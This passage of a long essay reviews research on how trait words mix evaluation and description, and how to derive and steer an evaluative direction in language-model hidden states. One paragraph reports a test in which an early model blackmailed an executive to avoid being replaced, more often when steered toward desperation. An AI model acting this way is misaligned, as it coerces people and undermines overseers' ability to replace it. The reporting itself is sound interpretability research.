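Peabody's evidence came from *trait inferences*, in which a judge learns that somebody has one trait and marks where that person probably falls on a scale for another. Crossed sets make some of these inferences informative. For example, a judge who knows only that a man is *cautious* may have to place him on a scale from *bold* to *timid*. *Bold* matches *cautious* in approval and *timid* matches it in description, so her answer shows whether she relied on evaluation or description.

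Peabody analysed many such sets with evaluation held constant and found two descriptive dimensions. One runs from tight (*thrifty*, *stingy*) to loose (*generous*, *extravagant*), and the other from assertive (*bold*, *rash*) to unassertive (*cautious*, *timid*). Saucier and colleagues report that he found the same two dimensions again when people judged nationalities.

But he had chosen adjectives that made this possible. According to the abstract of his follow-up, *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), in 1967 he classified trait adjectives, selected from those in which he could separate evaluation from description, and left out the rest. The study is good evidence that people use description independently of approval when they have the vocabulary to do so, but it provides little evidence of how often they have it.

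Psychologists at the time mostly treated evaluation as the main thing people perceive in each other's personalities, so Peabody's emphasis on description was controversial. In *Evaluative and descriptive aspects in personality perception* (1970), he replied to Rosenberg and Olshan, and to Felipe, by reexamining the evidence, including theirs. He drew three conclusions. Across many traits, evaluation and description have about equal influence on which traits people expect to find together. When people judge one trait at a time, description matters more if the traits are closely related in description. When people combine several traits into one judgment, the effects of description grow stronger.

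How important description seems depends partly on how researchers analyse the ratings that remain after they remove evaluation. They can use correlations, which rescale every trait to the same spread, or covariances, which don't. Suppose that removing evaluation leaves almost no variation in the ratings for *honest* but a good deal in those for *thrifty*. Correlations give both traits the same weight, which can make description seem more important than it is. Saucier and colleagues used covariances, citing Rosenberg and Olshan among others in support.

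Years into the argument, Peabody was still answering a critic, De Boeck, who had found an evaluative factor by a different procedure (*In Search Of An Evaluative Factor*, 1978). The answer may depend on who is judging. *Trait Attribution* asked 157 British secondary school students to choose two of six adjectives relating to drug use. Both evaluation and description affected the choices, but when the two conflicted, students with more extreme attitudes tended to ignore the description and pick words that matched in approval. Russell's joke may therefore be most accurate about people with strong feelings on the subject.

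In 1984 Peabody added words for achievement and affiliation, which he had left out of his earlier work. Ten undergraduates inferred where a person with each of 120 traits would fall on 55 scales. Of these, 90 traits and 40 scales came from the earlier work. The factors at first mixed evaluation with description, but he could rotate them to separate general evaluation from the descriptive dimensions. There were now three large descriptive dimensions.

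Peabody and Goldberg suggest why some trait words are hard to fit into crossed sets. Some traits have a respectable opposite. Assertive people can be forceful or domineering, and unassertive people can be modest or submissive. Conscientiousness and friendliness have no respectable opposite, so Peabody and Goldberg called the other ends *nonconscientiousness* and *nonaffiliation*. English has plenty of words for an unfriendly person, but it is hard to think of one that is a compliment. Researchers who use only crossed sets must therefore leave out much of the vocabulary of praise and blame.

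### Sets for firmness

In *A model of "substance" and "evaluation" in person judgments*, Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015) discuss the set *firm*, *severe*, *lenient* and *lax*, which they credit to research that Borkenau and Ostendorf published in 1989. This set concerns firmness, unlike the two that Saucier and colleagues quote from Peabody. Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues describe *firm* and *severe* as similar in substance but different in evaluation, and say the same of *lenient* and *lax*.

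*Firm* here means the opposite of lenient, whereas in Russell's joke it is about not changing one's mind. A firm teacher holds her pupils to the rules, but she may still change her mind readily when a colleague gives her a good argument. Once Saucier and colleagues had removed desirability from their American ratings of real people, *firm* grouped with *stern*, *rigid* and *cold*, which fits the first sense. In Russell's sense, the favourable opposite of *firm* would be something like *flexible*, and the unfavourable opposite something like *fickle*. *Firm*, *obstinate*, *flexible* and *fickle* would then make a crossed set, but this is a proposal, and nobody seems to have collected ratings for it.

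Two of Peabody and Goldberg's scales come close, however. *Persistent* (versus *nonpersistent*) loads 0.42 on evaluation, 0.14 on tightness and 0.35 on assertiveness. *Flexible* (versus *inflexible*) loads 0.32, −0.40 and −0.19 on the same three factors. The loadings sum to 0.74 on evaluation, −0.26 on tightness and 0.16 on assertiveness. The evaluation sum is larger than the one for money, but the pair still leans slightly towards looseness. Some imbalance is expected because flexibility and persistence are not exact opposites.

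Leising and colleagues also give a formula that makes the idea behind such sets precise. When somebody rates a person on a trait word, the rating is

rating = *t* × *T* + *a* × *A* + error

*T* is what the person is really like, and *A* is how much the rater likes him. For each word, *t* is how strongly ratings on it reflect what the person is like, and *a* is how strongly they reflect liking. *Firm* and *severe* should have about the same *t* but different values of *a*. A perfect emotive conjugation would keep *T* and *t* the same while *a* fell from one term to the next. Earlier work had treated the weights *t* and *a* as either high or low, but Leising and colleagues point out that they can take any value in between.

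Leising and colleagues tested the formula on about 80,000 ratings. Liking someone had no reliable effect on ratings overall, but it raised them on favourable words and lowered them on unfavourable ones. A word's desirability made no detectable difference to how closely ratings on it followed what the person was like. Accounting for desirability reduced the variance between words in the effect of liking from 0.053 to 0.006. A word's *a* is therefore close to how desirable the word sounds, which other people have already measured. No comparable shortcut exists for checking that two words describe the same quality.

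### Groups that agree about what each other are like

If evaluation and description are separate in ordinary use, hostile groups should be able to agree about each other's character while choosing different words for it. Peabody (1968) tested this in *Group Judgments In The Philippines* with Filipinos and Chinese people living in the Philippines. Members of both groups judged four peoples (the Chinese in the Philippines, Filipinos, Americans and Japanese) on 14 pairs of scales. One pair might be *thrifty* to *extravagant* and *generous* to *stingy*. Pairing the scales let him calculate evaluation and description separately, as with the heir and the tradesman.

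The groups tended to disagree when evaluating each other but agree when describing each other. They judged the Chinese to be tight and unassertive, the Japanese tight and assertive, the Filipinos looser and unassertive, and the Americans assertive with a mixture of tight and loose characteristics. Russell's joke follows the same pattern, with pronouns instead of nations. One group could call itself thrifty while its neighbours called it stingy, and both would be placing it at the same end of the same dimension.

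Agreement of this kind doesn't make a description true, since two groups can share a stereotype. It also doesn't always occur. Peabody and Shmelyov (1996), in *Psychological Characteristics Of Russians*, report that Russians judged their own nation to be impulse-expressive, the loose end of the dimension, though outsiders had earlier judged them differently. They call the Russians "a dramatic exception" to the usual match between students' judgments and other information.

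People's ratings of themselves also match other people's ratings of them more closely on description than on evaluation. Saucier and colleagues compared how 361 Germans rated themselves with how an acquaintance rated them. The correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.56 on sets of six words that balanced approval with disapproval. It averaged 0.52 on scales for the *Big Five*, the most widely used set of personality factors, which mix evaluation with description, and 0.44 on words that mainly expressed general evaluation. The balanced sets were also less consistent internally, which tends to lower correlations. Correcting for that raised the three averages to 0.86, 0.64 and 0.59, though Saucier and colleagues warn against taking the corrected figures at face value. If people used trait words only to express approval, removing most of the approval should have reduced agreement.

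### Choosing pairs today

In the same work, Saucier and colleagues asked whether the descriptive dimensions would emerge from words that nobody had picked for the purpose. They used self-ratings from 320 American students on 435 English adjectives and from 393 adults on 430 German ones. Other people had already rated how desirable each word was. For each participant, they predicted the self-ratings from the words' desirability and subtracted that prediction. They then ran a factor analysis on the remainder.

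The dimensions tight versus loose and assertive versus unassertive appeared in both languages, though the German factors were rotated about 45 degrees from the American ones. In the German data, the words for *generous* and *extravagant*, which describe spending freely with approval and disapproval, were both at the loose end because approval no longer separated them. The words for *miserly* and *stingy* were both at the tight end. *Evaluative And Descriptive Dimensions From Italian Personality Factors* (2000) extends the approach to Italian.

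Saucier and colleagues then drew up eight lists of English adjectives, one for each segment of a circle formed by the two dimensions. They balanced each list so that its average desirability was between 5.04 and 5.27 on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral. A researcher could search each list for pairs of words with opposite evaluations, but the segments are so broad that two words from the same list may not form a minimal pair. The list that contains *firm* also contains *brave*, *independent* and *callous*. Bravery and callousness may both be traits of tight, assertive people, but they are different kinds of conduct.

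A researcher can look up the size of the gap in approval between two words. *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability* (Britz, Rader and colleagues, 2022) provides norms for 500 adjectives, based on ratings from 822 native speakers of English in the United States. About 200 people rated each word's *valence*, meaning how positive or negative the trait was for them personally, from −3 to +3. Another 200 or so rated its social desirability on the same scale, and both groups rated how easily other people can observe the trait, from 1 to 4.

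Valence and social desirability were almost the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.99. Only eight words averaged above zero on one scale and below zero on the other. *Eccentric* scored 0.31 for valence and −0.30 for desirability, so people like eccentricity slightly more than they think society does. Few words scored near zero on either scale, which agrees with Bentham's difficulty in finding neutral names.

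With these norms, a researcher can build crossed sets in which the two gaps in approval are equal, which avoids the leftover evaluation in the description sum for the money words. The list also gives each word's length and frequency. Favourable words tend to be more common (the correlations are 0.23 and 0.21 in two collections of text), so a researcher who compares good words with bad ones without controlling for frequency could mistake its effect for one of evaluation. The observability ratings offer a modest check on whether two words describe the same trait. *Loud*, at 3.76, is the easiest trait to observe and *unfaithful*, at 1.98, is the hardest. If the two words in a proposed pair differ widely on this scale, they probably describe different things. Similar scores don't show that the words describe the same thing, since two unrelated traits can be equally easy to observe.

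Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, used the norms in the opposite design, holding evaluation constant while changing the description. They wanted personality questionnaires on which language models could not simply pick the nicest answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of 98 personality statements, and the researchers compared these ratings with the human norms. They then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits. The desirability gap within a pair averaged 0.03 on a nine-point scale, and the largest was 0.18.

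Nine models answered the questionnaire twice, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. Being told to make a good impression shifted their answers a great deal when they rated statements one at a time, but much less when they had to compare the two statements in a matched pair. So it is practical to match words closely on evaluation, because raters can score how favorable each word is.

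### Donald, who was adventurous or reckless

The studies so far concern how people choose trait words. Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977), in *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*, tested what the words do to somebody who hears them. They began with 20 pairs of adjectives that referred to similar behaviour but differed in desirability, and wrote a short description to suit both members of each pair. Thirty pilot participants each chose a single word for every description. The experimenters kept the four that split opinion most evenly:

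- *adventurous* (43%) or *reckless* (43%)
- *self-confident* (50%) or *conceited* (40%)
- *independent* (43%) or *aloof* (43%)
- *persistent* (53%) or *stubborn* (43%)

The percentages include people who used another word with much the same meaning. The four descriptions made up a paragraph about a man named Donald, who had shot the Colorado rapids, knew he was good at many things, had little contact with other people and rarely changed his mind.

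Sixty Princeton undergraduates took part in what they believed were two separate studies. In the first, supposedly about perception, they named the background colours of ten slides. Before each slide they heard a word to remember and repeat afterwards. Four of the ten words were trait terms. Some students heard the favourable member of each pair, and others heard the unfavourable one. For comparison, two further groups heard words that were equally pleasant or unpleasant but did not fit Donald. On a likability scale from 0 to 600, the favourable sets averaged 416 and 418, and the unfavourable sets averaged 149 and 152.

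The students then read about Donald in a "reading comprehension" study. Forty of them, ten for each set of words, had to sum up each of the four aspects of his personality in one word. The table shows how many students in each group used mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable words.

| Words heard beforehand | Mostly favourable | Mostly unfavourable | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| adventurous, self-confident, independent, persistent | 7 | 1 | 2 |
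| reckless, conceited, aloof, stubborn | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| obedient, neat, satirical, grateful | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| disrespectful, listless, clumsy, sly | 5 | 3 | 2 |

More than half the trait words the students used (55%) were new words, such as *daring* for *adventurous* or *loner* for *aloof*, rather than repeats of what they had heard. The pattern held when the experimenters counted only the new words.

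The groups that heard inapplicable words matter most for Russell's view. If *reckless* affected the students only by making them feel disapproving, *clumsy* and *sly* should have done the same, since people dislike those traits about as much. They had no such effect, and the small difference in the table is in the opposite direction. So the students' judgments of Donald followed a word's evaluation only when its description fitted him. That is hard to explain if evaluation is a feeling that works separately from what the word describes, though groups of ten are too small to rule out a weaker effect of approval alone.

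The students also rated how desirable Donald was, from −5 to +5. Right after reading, those who had heard the applicable favourable words gave him an average of 0.8 and those who had heard the applicable unfavourable ones gave him 0.3, a difference that could easily be chance. When they returned 10 to 14 days later, the averages were 1.0 and −0.8, a difference that only just reached statistical significance with 20 students in each group. Higgins and colleagues suggest that the students at first noticed their choice of words was slanted and allowed for it, but later stopped doing so.

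Both times, the experimenters also asked everybody to write out the paragraph from memory. The words people had heard made no reliable difference to which facts they reproduced or how they slanted them. As in Russell's joke, the students seem to have had the same facts in mind but different opinions of the man, though they were expecting a comprehension test and had probably tried to memorize the text. In another study, Higgins and Rholes asked people to summarize information about someone for an audience, and did find that the way people reproduced the facts was related to the category they put him in.

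The paragraph also gives separate evidence for the two words in each pair. Donald finished whatever he had decided to do, however long or difficult it was, which supports *persistent*. He also rarely changed his mind, even when changing it would have been better, which supports *stubborn*. Likewise, climbing Mount McKinley sounds adventurous, while piloting a jet-powered boat without knowing much about boats sounds reckless. A student who had just heard *persistent* or *stubborn* may have given more weight to the sentence that supported that word.

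## From word pairs to an evaluative direction

Higgins and colleagues had to infer from the students' answers how hearing *stubborn* rather than *persistent* had affected them. A researcher studying a language model can examine its internal state directly. She can put each word in turn into the same sentence, save the hidden state each time and subtract one from the other. She can then combine many such differences into a single evaluative direction using only arithmetic, but what the direction represents depends on the words, sentences, tokens and layers she chooses.

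### The procedure

Suppose she starts with one of Peabody's crossed sets, which consists of the pairs *thrifty*/*stingy* and *generous*/*extravagant*. She writes sentences with a gap at the end, such as "When it comes to money, my neighbour is ___." and "After ten years in the same office, I would call him ___." She puts every term into every sentence, so the two sentences in each subtraction differ only in that term.

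She runs each completed sentence through the model and saves the hidden state at one token after one layer. For each pair and each sentence, she subtracts the hidden state for the disapproving term from the hidden state for the approving one. The average of all the differences is her estimate of the evaluative direction:

*v* = (1 / *nm*) Σᵢ Σₛ [*h*(*s*, *aᵢ*) − *h*(*s*, *bᵢ*)]

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *m* the number of sentences. The approving and disapproving terms of pair *i* are *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*, and *h*(*s*, *aᵢ*) is the hidden state when *aᵢ* fills the gap in sentence *s*. With two pairs and 50 sentences, *v* is the average of 100 differences. Wang and colleagues made their vector for *treasury* and *bank* in much the same way. They took the difference between two averages, which equals the average of the differences.

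To score a new sentence, the researcher multiplies each number in its hidden state by the matching number in *v* and adds up the products. The higher the total, the further the sentence lies towards the approving end.

At the term itself, the difference between the hidden states includes everything that distinguishes the two words, even spelling. Reading the hidden states at a later token that both sentences share, such as the full stop, avoids some of this. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, two prompts. In one, a marriage had been "really hard" lately and in the other "really good", and both continued with the same words about an anniversary party. In early layers, the readings for happiness differed mainly at *hard* and *good*. In late layers, they still differed during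 the identical words about the party. A late layer at a shared token therefore shows what the model has carried forward from the word.

Another drawback of early layers is that they may not register negation. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "feeling" an emotion and "not feeling" it gave similar readings at the emotion word in early layers, and differed only in middle to late layers. In an early layer, "not stingy" might look much like "stingy". For most of their work, they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions for personality traits separated trait adjectives best in middle to late layers. A researcher can try several layers, but should choose between them on pairs that she doesn't use in the final test. Otherwise, she may pick a layer that happens to work well on the test pairs, which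 would inflate her results.

### The assumption of independence

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, explain when such a subtraction isolates a concept. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because all four combinations exist: *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian aren't separable, because a word can't be changed in both ways at once.

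The method assumes that evaluation and description are causally separable. *Thrifty*, *stingy*, *generous* and *extravagant* fit the four combinations of evaluation and description less neatly than the royal titles fit theirs, because going from *thrifty* to *stingy* changes who goes without as well as the approval. For friendliness, one combination is nearly missing, since English has hardly any words that praise people for being unfriendly. And if McDowell is right, a thick term has no separate description that could stay fixed while the approval changed.

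The reason for requiring separability comes from how a model chooses its next word. After the last layer, it compares the hidden state *c* with a stored vector for each word it could produce. The odds of one word against another depend only on the difference between their vectors:

odds of *queen* against *king* = exp[*c* · (**queen** − **king**)]

The names in bold are the stored vectors, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. If the vectors for *woman* and *man*, *aunt* and *uncle* and so on all differ along the same direction, one quantity governs the odds for every such pair. A researcher can change that quantity by adding a vector to *c*. If the added vector is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for *roi* and *king*, the odds of French against English don't change. For evaluation, the added vector would have to raise the odds of *thrifty*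 against *stingy* without changing the odds between words that differ only in description.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, including ten about verbs and four about translation, in a version of Llama 2, an older Meta model. For each concept, they calculated the difference between the stored vectors for the two words in each pair, then compared each difference with the average of the others. For 26 concepts, the differences were much more similar to one another than those between random pairs of words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

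One pair can illustrate several concepts. *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on LessWrong, notes that *king* and *queen* also differ in their first letter and are neighbouring cards in a pack. Averaging over pairs removes an unwanted difference unless it recurs in every pair. For example, *uncle* and *aunt* share the change of gender but not the change from *k* to *q*.

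The mathematical guarantees cover only the last layer, where the model compares the hidden state directly with words, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In the middle layers, where readings of sentiment have usually worked best, researchers can rely only on experiments.

Park and colleagues also offer a way to check whether two concepts are separable. They rescale the coordinates according to how word vectors vary across the whole vocabulary, then test whether the concepts' directions are perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the same measure to pairs of languages, treating values near zero as a sign of separability and systematic departures from zero as leftover association. A researcher could compare evaluation with restraint in spending this way. But a value near zero is weak evidence of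 separability because, as Lee and colleagues explain, even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### A worked example

Three coordinates are enough to show what crossing removes and what it leaves. The first stands for evaluation, the second for restraint in spending, and the third for excess, meaning how far someone goes beyond what the situation calls for. The numbers are invented, not measured from a model.

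| Term | Evaluation | Restraint in spending | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| thrifty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| stingy | −1 | 1.6 | 1 |
| generous | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| extravagant | −1 | −1.6 | 1 |

The stingy person holds on to money more tightly than the thrifty one, and the extravagant person parts with it more freely than the generous one. Subtracting within each pair gives:

thrifty − stingy = (2, −0.6, −1)

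generous − extravagant = (2, 0.6, −1)

average = (2, 0, −1)

The first pair alone would produce a vector that lowers restraint a little, and the second pair a vector that raises it. Averaging the two cancels the change in restraint but not the change in excess, because both disapproving words imply excess and neither approving word does. Adding the average to a hidden state would therefore both raise approval and reduce excess, so the model might describe a miser as someone who saves sensibly.

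She might hope to notice the problem by checking whether her pairs agree. The usual measure is the *cosine* of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here it is

(2 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.6 + 1 × 1) / (2² + 0.6² + 1²) = 4.64 / 5.36 = 0.87

Without the third coordinate, the cosine would be only 0.83, so the excess that contaminates both differences also makes them agree better. Agreement shows that the pairs have something in common, but not that it is purely evaluation. The check that leaves out one pair at a time has the same weakness.

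Adding *brave* and *reckless* would not help, since recklessness also involves going too far. The researcher could instead estimate a direction for excess by comparing sentences about suitcases over and under an airline's weight limit, then subtract the part of the average that lies along that direction. If the direction were exactly (0, 0, 1), she would be left with (2, 0, 0), which is pure evaluation. But people generally dislike being over a limit, so suppose the direction is (−0.5, 0, 1). Removing it leaves (1.2, 0, 0.6). This vector is as far from pure evaluation as the original, about 27 degrees, but the excess is now on the approving side.

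She may not be able to find a cleaner direction for excess, because Elstein and Hurka's work suggests an analysis of *firm* and *obstinate* on which "too long" and "too much" are themselves evaluations. It might be more useful to compare the crossed pairs with thin terms such as *good* and *bad*. If the two give noticeably different directions, the difference may show what the trait words add.

### Other things that vary with evaluation

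Near-synonyms rarely differ in only one respect. Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, labelled nouns and adjectives on six aspects of connotation, including social value, politeness and associated emotions. Of 2,216 synonym pairs, 74.3% differed on at least one aspect. The labels came automatically from older word lists and matched human judgments only 64.2% of the time on average, so some of these differences are probably errors.

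In their list, *persistent* was classed as socially valuable and *relentless* as the opposite, but such direct opposites were unusual. In most pairs that differed on an aspect, one word was neutral. A researcher who needs near-synonyms with opposite evaluations will therefore have few to choose from, and may accept pairs that also differ in other ways.

Intensity is a particular problem with Russell's triple because its words become more heated as they become less approving. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes a V-shaped pattern that psychologists have found in human ratings of emotions. Neutral states are at the bottom, and both very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions tend to be high in *arousal*, or intensity. The paper reports a similar shape in the hidden states of two models that were classifying Reddit comments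 by emotion. Subtracting a strong insult from mild praise would therefore mix intensity with evaluation. A researcher can avoid this by choosing two words that are equally far from neutral in the ratings that Britz and colleagues collected.

Park and colleagues used *bad* and *terrible* as an example of a common word and a less common synonym, but the two also differ in strength, so their direction for frequency may include some intensity. It was still one of the 26 directions on which word pairs agreed, so models probably distinguish common words from rare ones consistently. Because favourable trait words tend to be more common than unfavourable ones, an evaluative direction may also include frequency. The simplest remedy is to match the two words in each pair on frequency. Otherwise the researcher can include pairs such as *resolute* and *stubborn*, in which the disapproving word is more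 common, until the difference in frequency averages out.

Rare words also tend to split into more tokens. *Pig-headed* will usually take several tokens where *firm* takes one, which spreads its meaning over several hidden states and shifts the position of every later word. Park and colleagues used only words that were a single token in Llama 2, a restriction that would exclude many words of praise and blame. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) extends the method of paired differences to words of several tokens. A simpler solution is to read the hidden state at the full stop and include some pairs in which the approving word is the longer one.

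Formality can also vary with evaluation, since many everyday insults are colloquial. Allaway and McKeown treat formality as part of politeness, on which *gentleman* and *man* differ. To separate formality from evaluation, the researcher can use both formal and informal words on each side, for instance by pairing *frugal* with *parsimonious* and *thrifty* with *stingy*. The researcher can also make a separate formality direction from the public pairs of formal and informal responses and check how closely the evaluative direction aligns with it.

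Some trait words have unrelated meanings. *Firm* can also mean a company, and ratings of isolated words don't separate these senses. The sentence has to make the intended sense clear, and must do so before the word appears if the researcher reads the hidden state at that word. Models such as Llama process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a word can't reflect anything that follows. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses contexts such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The hidden state at *bank* can reflect *steep* or *local* but not *water* or *money*, while the hidden state at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence.

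Using the same pronoun on both sides of a pair keeps grammatical person constant within it, but a direction calculated from "he is" pairs may not carry over to "I am". Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions for the current speaker's emotions were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's emotions. The same held when they replaced the human and the assistant with two generic characters. Whose turn it is to speak differs from grammatical person, but the result is a good reason to calculate *v* separately for *I*, *you* and *he*, and to compare the three before averaging them.

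### Emotion vectors built from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues avoided most of the problems with individual words by working from stories. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about a character who felt each one, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue, thoughts and bodily sensations. In one story about a nervous athlete, the narrator paces outside the coach's office and keeps wiping his palms on his jeans.

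For each story, they averaged the hidden states from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all 1,200 stories for that emotion and subtracted the mean for all the emotions:

emotion vector = average for that emotion's stories − average for all emotions

Because every emotion had the same 100 topics, the topics should largely cancel, just as shared sentences do with word pairs.

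Some of the vectors still responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers had a model write dialogues with no emotional content, such as requests for facts or help with code, and recorded the hidden states. They then used *principal component analysis* to find the directions along which these states varied most. Because the dialogues were emotionless, these directions probably reflect something else, such as subject matter or format. The researchers took enough of the top directions to account for half the variation, and removed from each emotion vector the part that lay along them. This made readings less noisy, though the main findings also held without it.

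The same step could help with trait words. Neutral text about household budgets would vary widely in how much people spend, so removing its main components should remove any restraint in spending left in the direction. The step would be less effective at removing excess if excess appears mainly in text that also expresses disapproval.

Stories about stinginess and thrift would describe different events. A writer who wants to show stinginess without naming it has to invent someone who goes without, and a writer who wants to show thrift has to avoid doing so. Word pairs keep the stated events the same, but they bring back the problems of frequency, tokens and formality. A direction found with both methods would be more convincing than one found with either alone.

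The emotion vectors passed several tests. In one, a user said he felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for *terrified* rose in the late layers, so the vector was responding to more than emotional words. They also found the main dimensions along which the 171 vectors differed. The largest accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant 45 of the emotions are. Another accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

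In a test where an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, it did so 22% of the time without steering, 72% with the vector for *desperate* added and never with the vector for *calm* added. The vectors for *happy* and *sad* both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

### Pleasant feelings and approved conduct

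The valence in that study is pleasantness, not approval. Four of the 171 emotions make a crossed set that would separate the two:

| | Usually approved | Usually disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | grateful | smug |
| Unpleasant | remorseful | envious |

A vector for pleasantness should score *smug* above *remorseful*, and a vector for approval should do the opposite. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but it would be a quick test of any vector a researcher wants to use for evaluation.

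Trait words alone would be much less useful for telling valence and social desirability apart because, as Britz and colleagues found, people's ratings of the two hardly differ for such words. The ratings can differ more for whole statements. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 language models and found one main dimension on which the models' answers differed. Three people then rated 300 of the items for several properties, including valence and social desirability. Each of these two was related to how closely an item followed the main dimension, but when the researchers considered all the properties together, only desirability still had a clear effect.

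Researchers use the word *valence* for both pleasantness and approval, so readers can't tell from the word alone which one a paper measures. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) defines it as roughly the pleasantness of a term. *Machine individuality* (2026) has models rate how "good, praising" or "bad, criticizing" a word is, which is much closer to approval. The vector in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) comes from passages about states such as contentment. One passage describes somebody watching over a pot of soup with nowhere to be before dark, and it doesn't praise that person.

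*Obstinate* and *stubborn* are on the list of 171 emotions, but *firm* and *pig-headed* are not, so no one can use the published vectors to subtract one of Russell's words from another. The stories were also about a character *feeling* obstinate at a particular moment, whereas Russell's words describe how someone habitually behaves. Sofroniew and colleagues group *obstinate* with *spiteful* as a negative, high-arousal emotion, so their vector for it may represent angry defiance more than ignoring good reasons.

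### Splitting denotation from connotation

Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, made an earlier attempt to separate the two parts of a word's meaning, using political language. They tried to split a term's vector into its *denotation*, what the term refers to, and its *connotation*, which they took to be its political slant. They used an older kind of word vector, which gives each word or phrase one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence it appears in. In vectors they trained on partisan news, terms clustered about as strongly by party as by subject.

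They needed a way for the system to distinguish connotation from denotation. For speeches in the US Congress between 1981 and 2011, they used the speaker's party as the label for connotation, and either the bill under discussion (out of 1,029) or its general topic (out of 41) as the label for denotation. For news articles, they used the publisher's political leaning as the label for connotation and had no label for denotation. They assumed that whatever the leaning did not explain was denotation, and trained the system to keep predicting which words appear near each other.

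One network turned each original vector into a denotation vector. From this new vector, one classifier predicted the bill or topic and another predicted the party. The network was trained to make the first classifier accurate and the second no better than guessing. Another network was trained the opposite way to produce connotation vectors. A further component was trained to reconstruct the original vector from the two new ones, which kept the networks from discarding everything the classifiers didn't need.

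The researchers judged the split by looking at each term's ten nearest neighbours. For strongly partisan terms in the version with topic labels, the results were:

| Vectors | Neighbours with the same topic | Neighbours with the same party |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 76% |
| Denotation | 53% | 59% |
| Connotation | 7% | 98% |

The split was therefore much cleaner for connotation than for denotation, where party still had a considerable influence.

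They also tried pairs of political euphemisms, which should move closer together in denotation and further apart in connotation. In the topic version, *estate tax* and *death tax* did so: their cosine similarity started at 0.89, rose by 0.08 in denotation and fell by 0.84 in connotation. *Undocumented workers* and *illegal aliens*, the pair in the title, moved the wrong way on both measures. Their similarity fell by 0.09 in denotation and rose by 0.14 in connotation. In the version trained on news, ten of the eleven pairs moved in the right direction on each measure, but none gained more than 0.05 in denotation.

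Some of these pairs would fail the same tests that *firm* and *obstinate* fail. *Estate tax* and *death tax* refer to the same tax, but the list also includes *waterboarding* and *interrogation*, and many interrogations don't involve waterboarding. A good denotation vector should distinguish terms that describe different things.

Webson and colleagues then used the vectors to rank news articles in a search system. With the original vectors, 57% of the results for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. With the denotation vectors, the results were almost evenly balanced, but when the researchers checked the top ten results for ten queries, the share of relevant articles had fallen from 0.78 to 0.37. Removing the slant had also removed much of the information the system used to find articles on the right subject, as one would expect if description and evaluation are hard to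 separate. The lack of labels for denotation may also have contributed, and the researchers thought adding them might improve the figure.

Party affiliation is only a rough proxy for approval. A Democrat and a Republican can both despise a politician but use different insults, and many of a party's favourite phrases express no approval.

Later work has mostly looked for directions in the hidden states of language models instead of training networks to split fixed word vectors. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) divides a model's space into a part that holds a concept, such as grammatical number, and a perpendicular part that holds everything else. Park and colleagues published their account of word pairs in the same year. Lee and colleagues list a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found a direction from liberal to conservative in the middle layers of three models. This direction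 is probably the closest successor to the signal that Webson and colleagues took from party labels.

A single direction may miss part of what a model represents. Webson and colleagues found that when they trained their system against a simple classifier, a more complex one could still recover the information the training was meant to remove. Removing one evaluative direction from a hidden state could likewise leave much of the evaluation in place. More encouragingly, Choi and Weber found that the arrangement of emotions was curved but close enough to straight for linear methods to work reasonably well.

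The distinction a researcher looks for also matters. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Linear classifiers distinguished black from white pieces in its hidden states with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Classifiers that instead distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99%. A model might similarly separate blame for harming others from blame for mismanaging one's own affairs, as the critique of Peabody's crossed sets suggests people do. If so, averaging *stingy* with *extravagant* would mix two separate directions.

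## Steering a model from one term to another

A researcher who has an evaluative direction can add it to a model's hidden states while the model writes and see what changes. In the closest published experiment, Wang and colleagues steered from one noun to a near neighbour, such as from *shame* to *guilt*. Their procedure could be adapted to *obstinate* and *firm*, but other recent experiments suggest several ways it might change more than the approval expressed.

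### The formula and its settings

The formula for steering is

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

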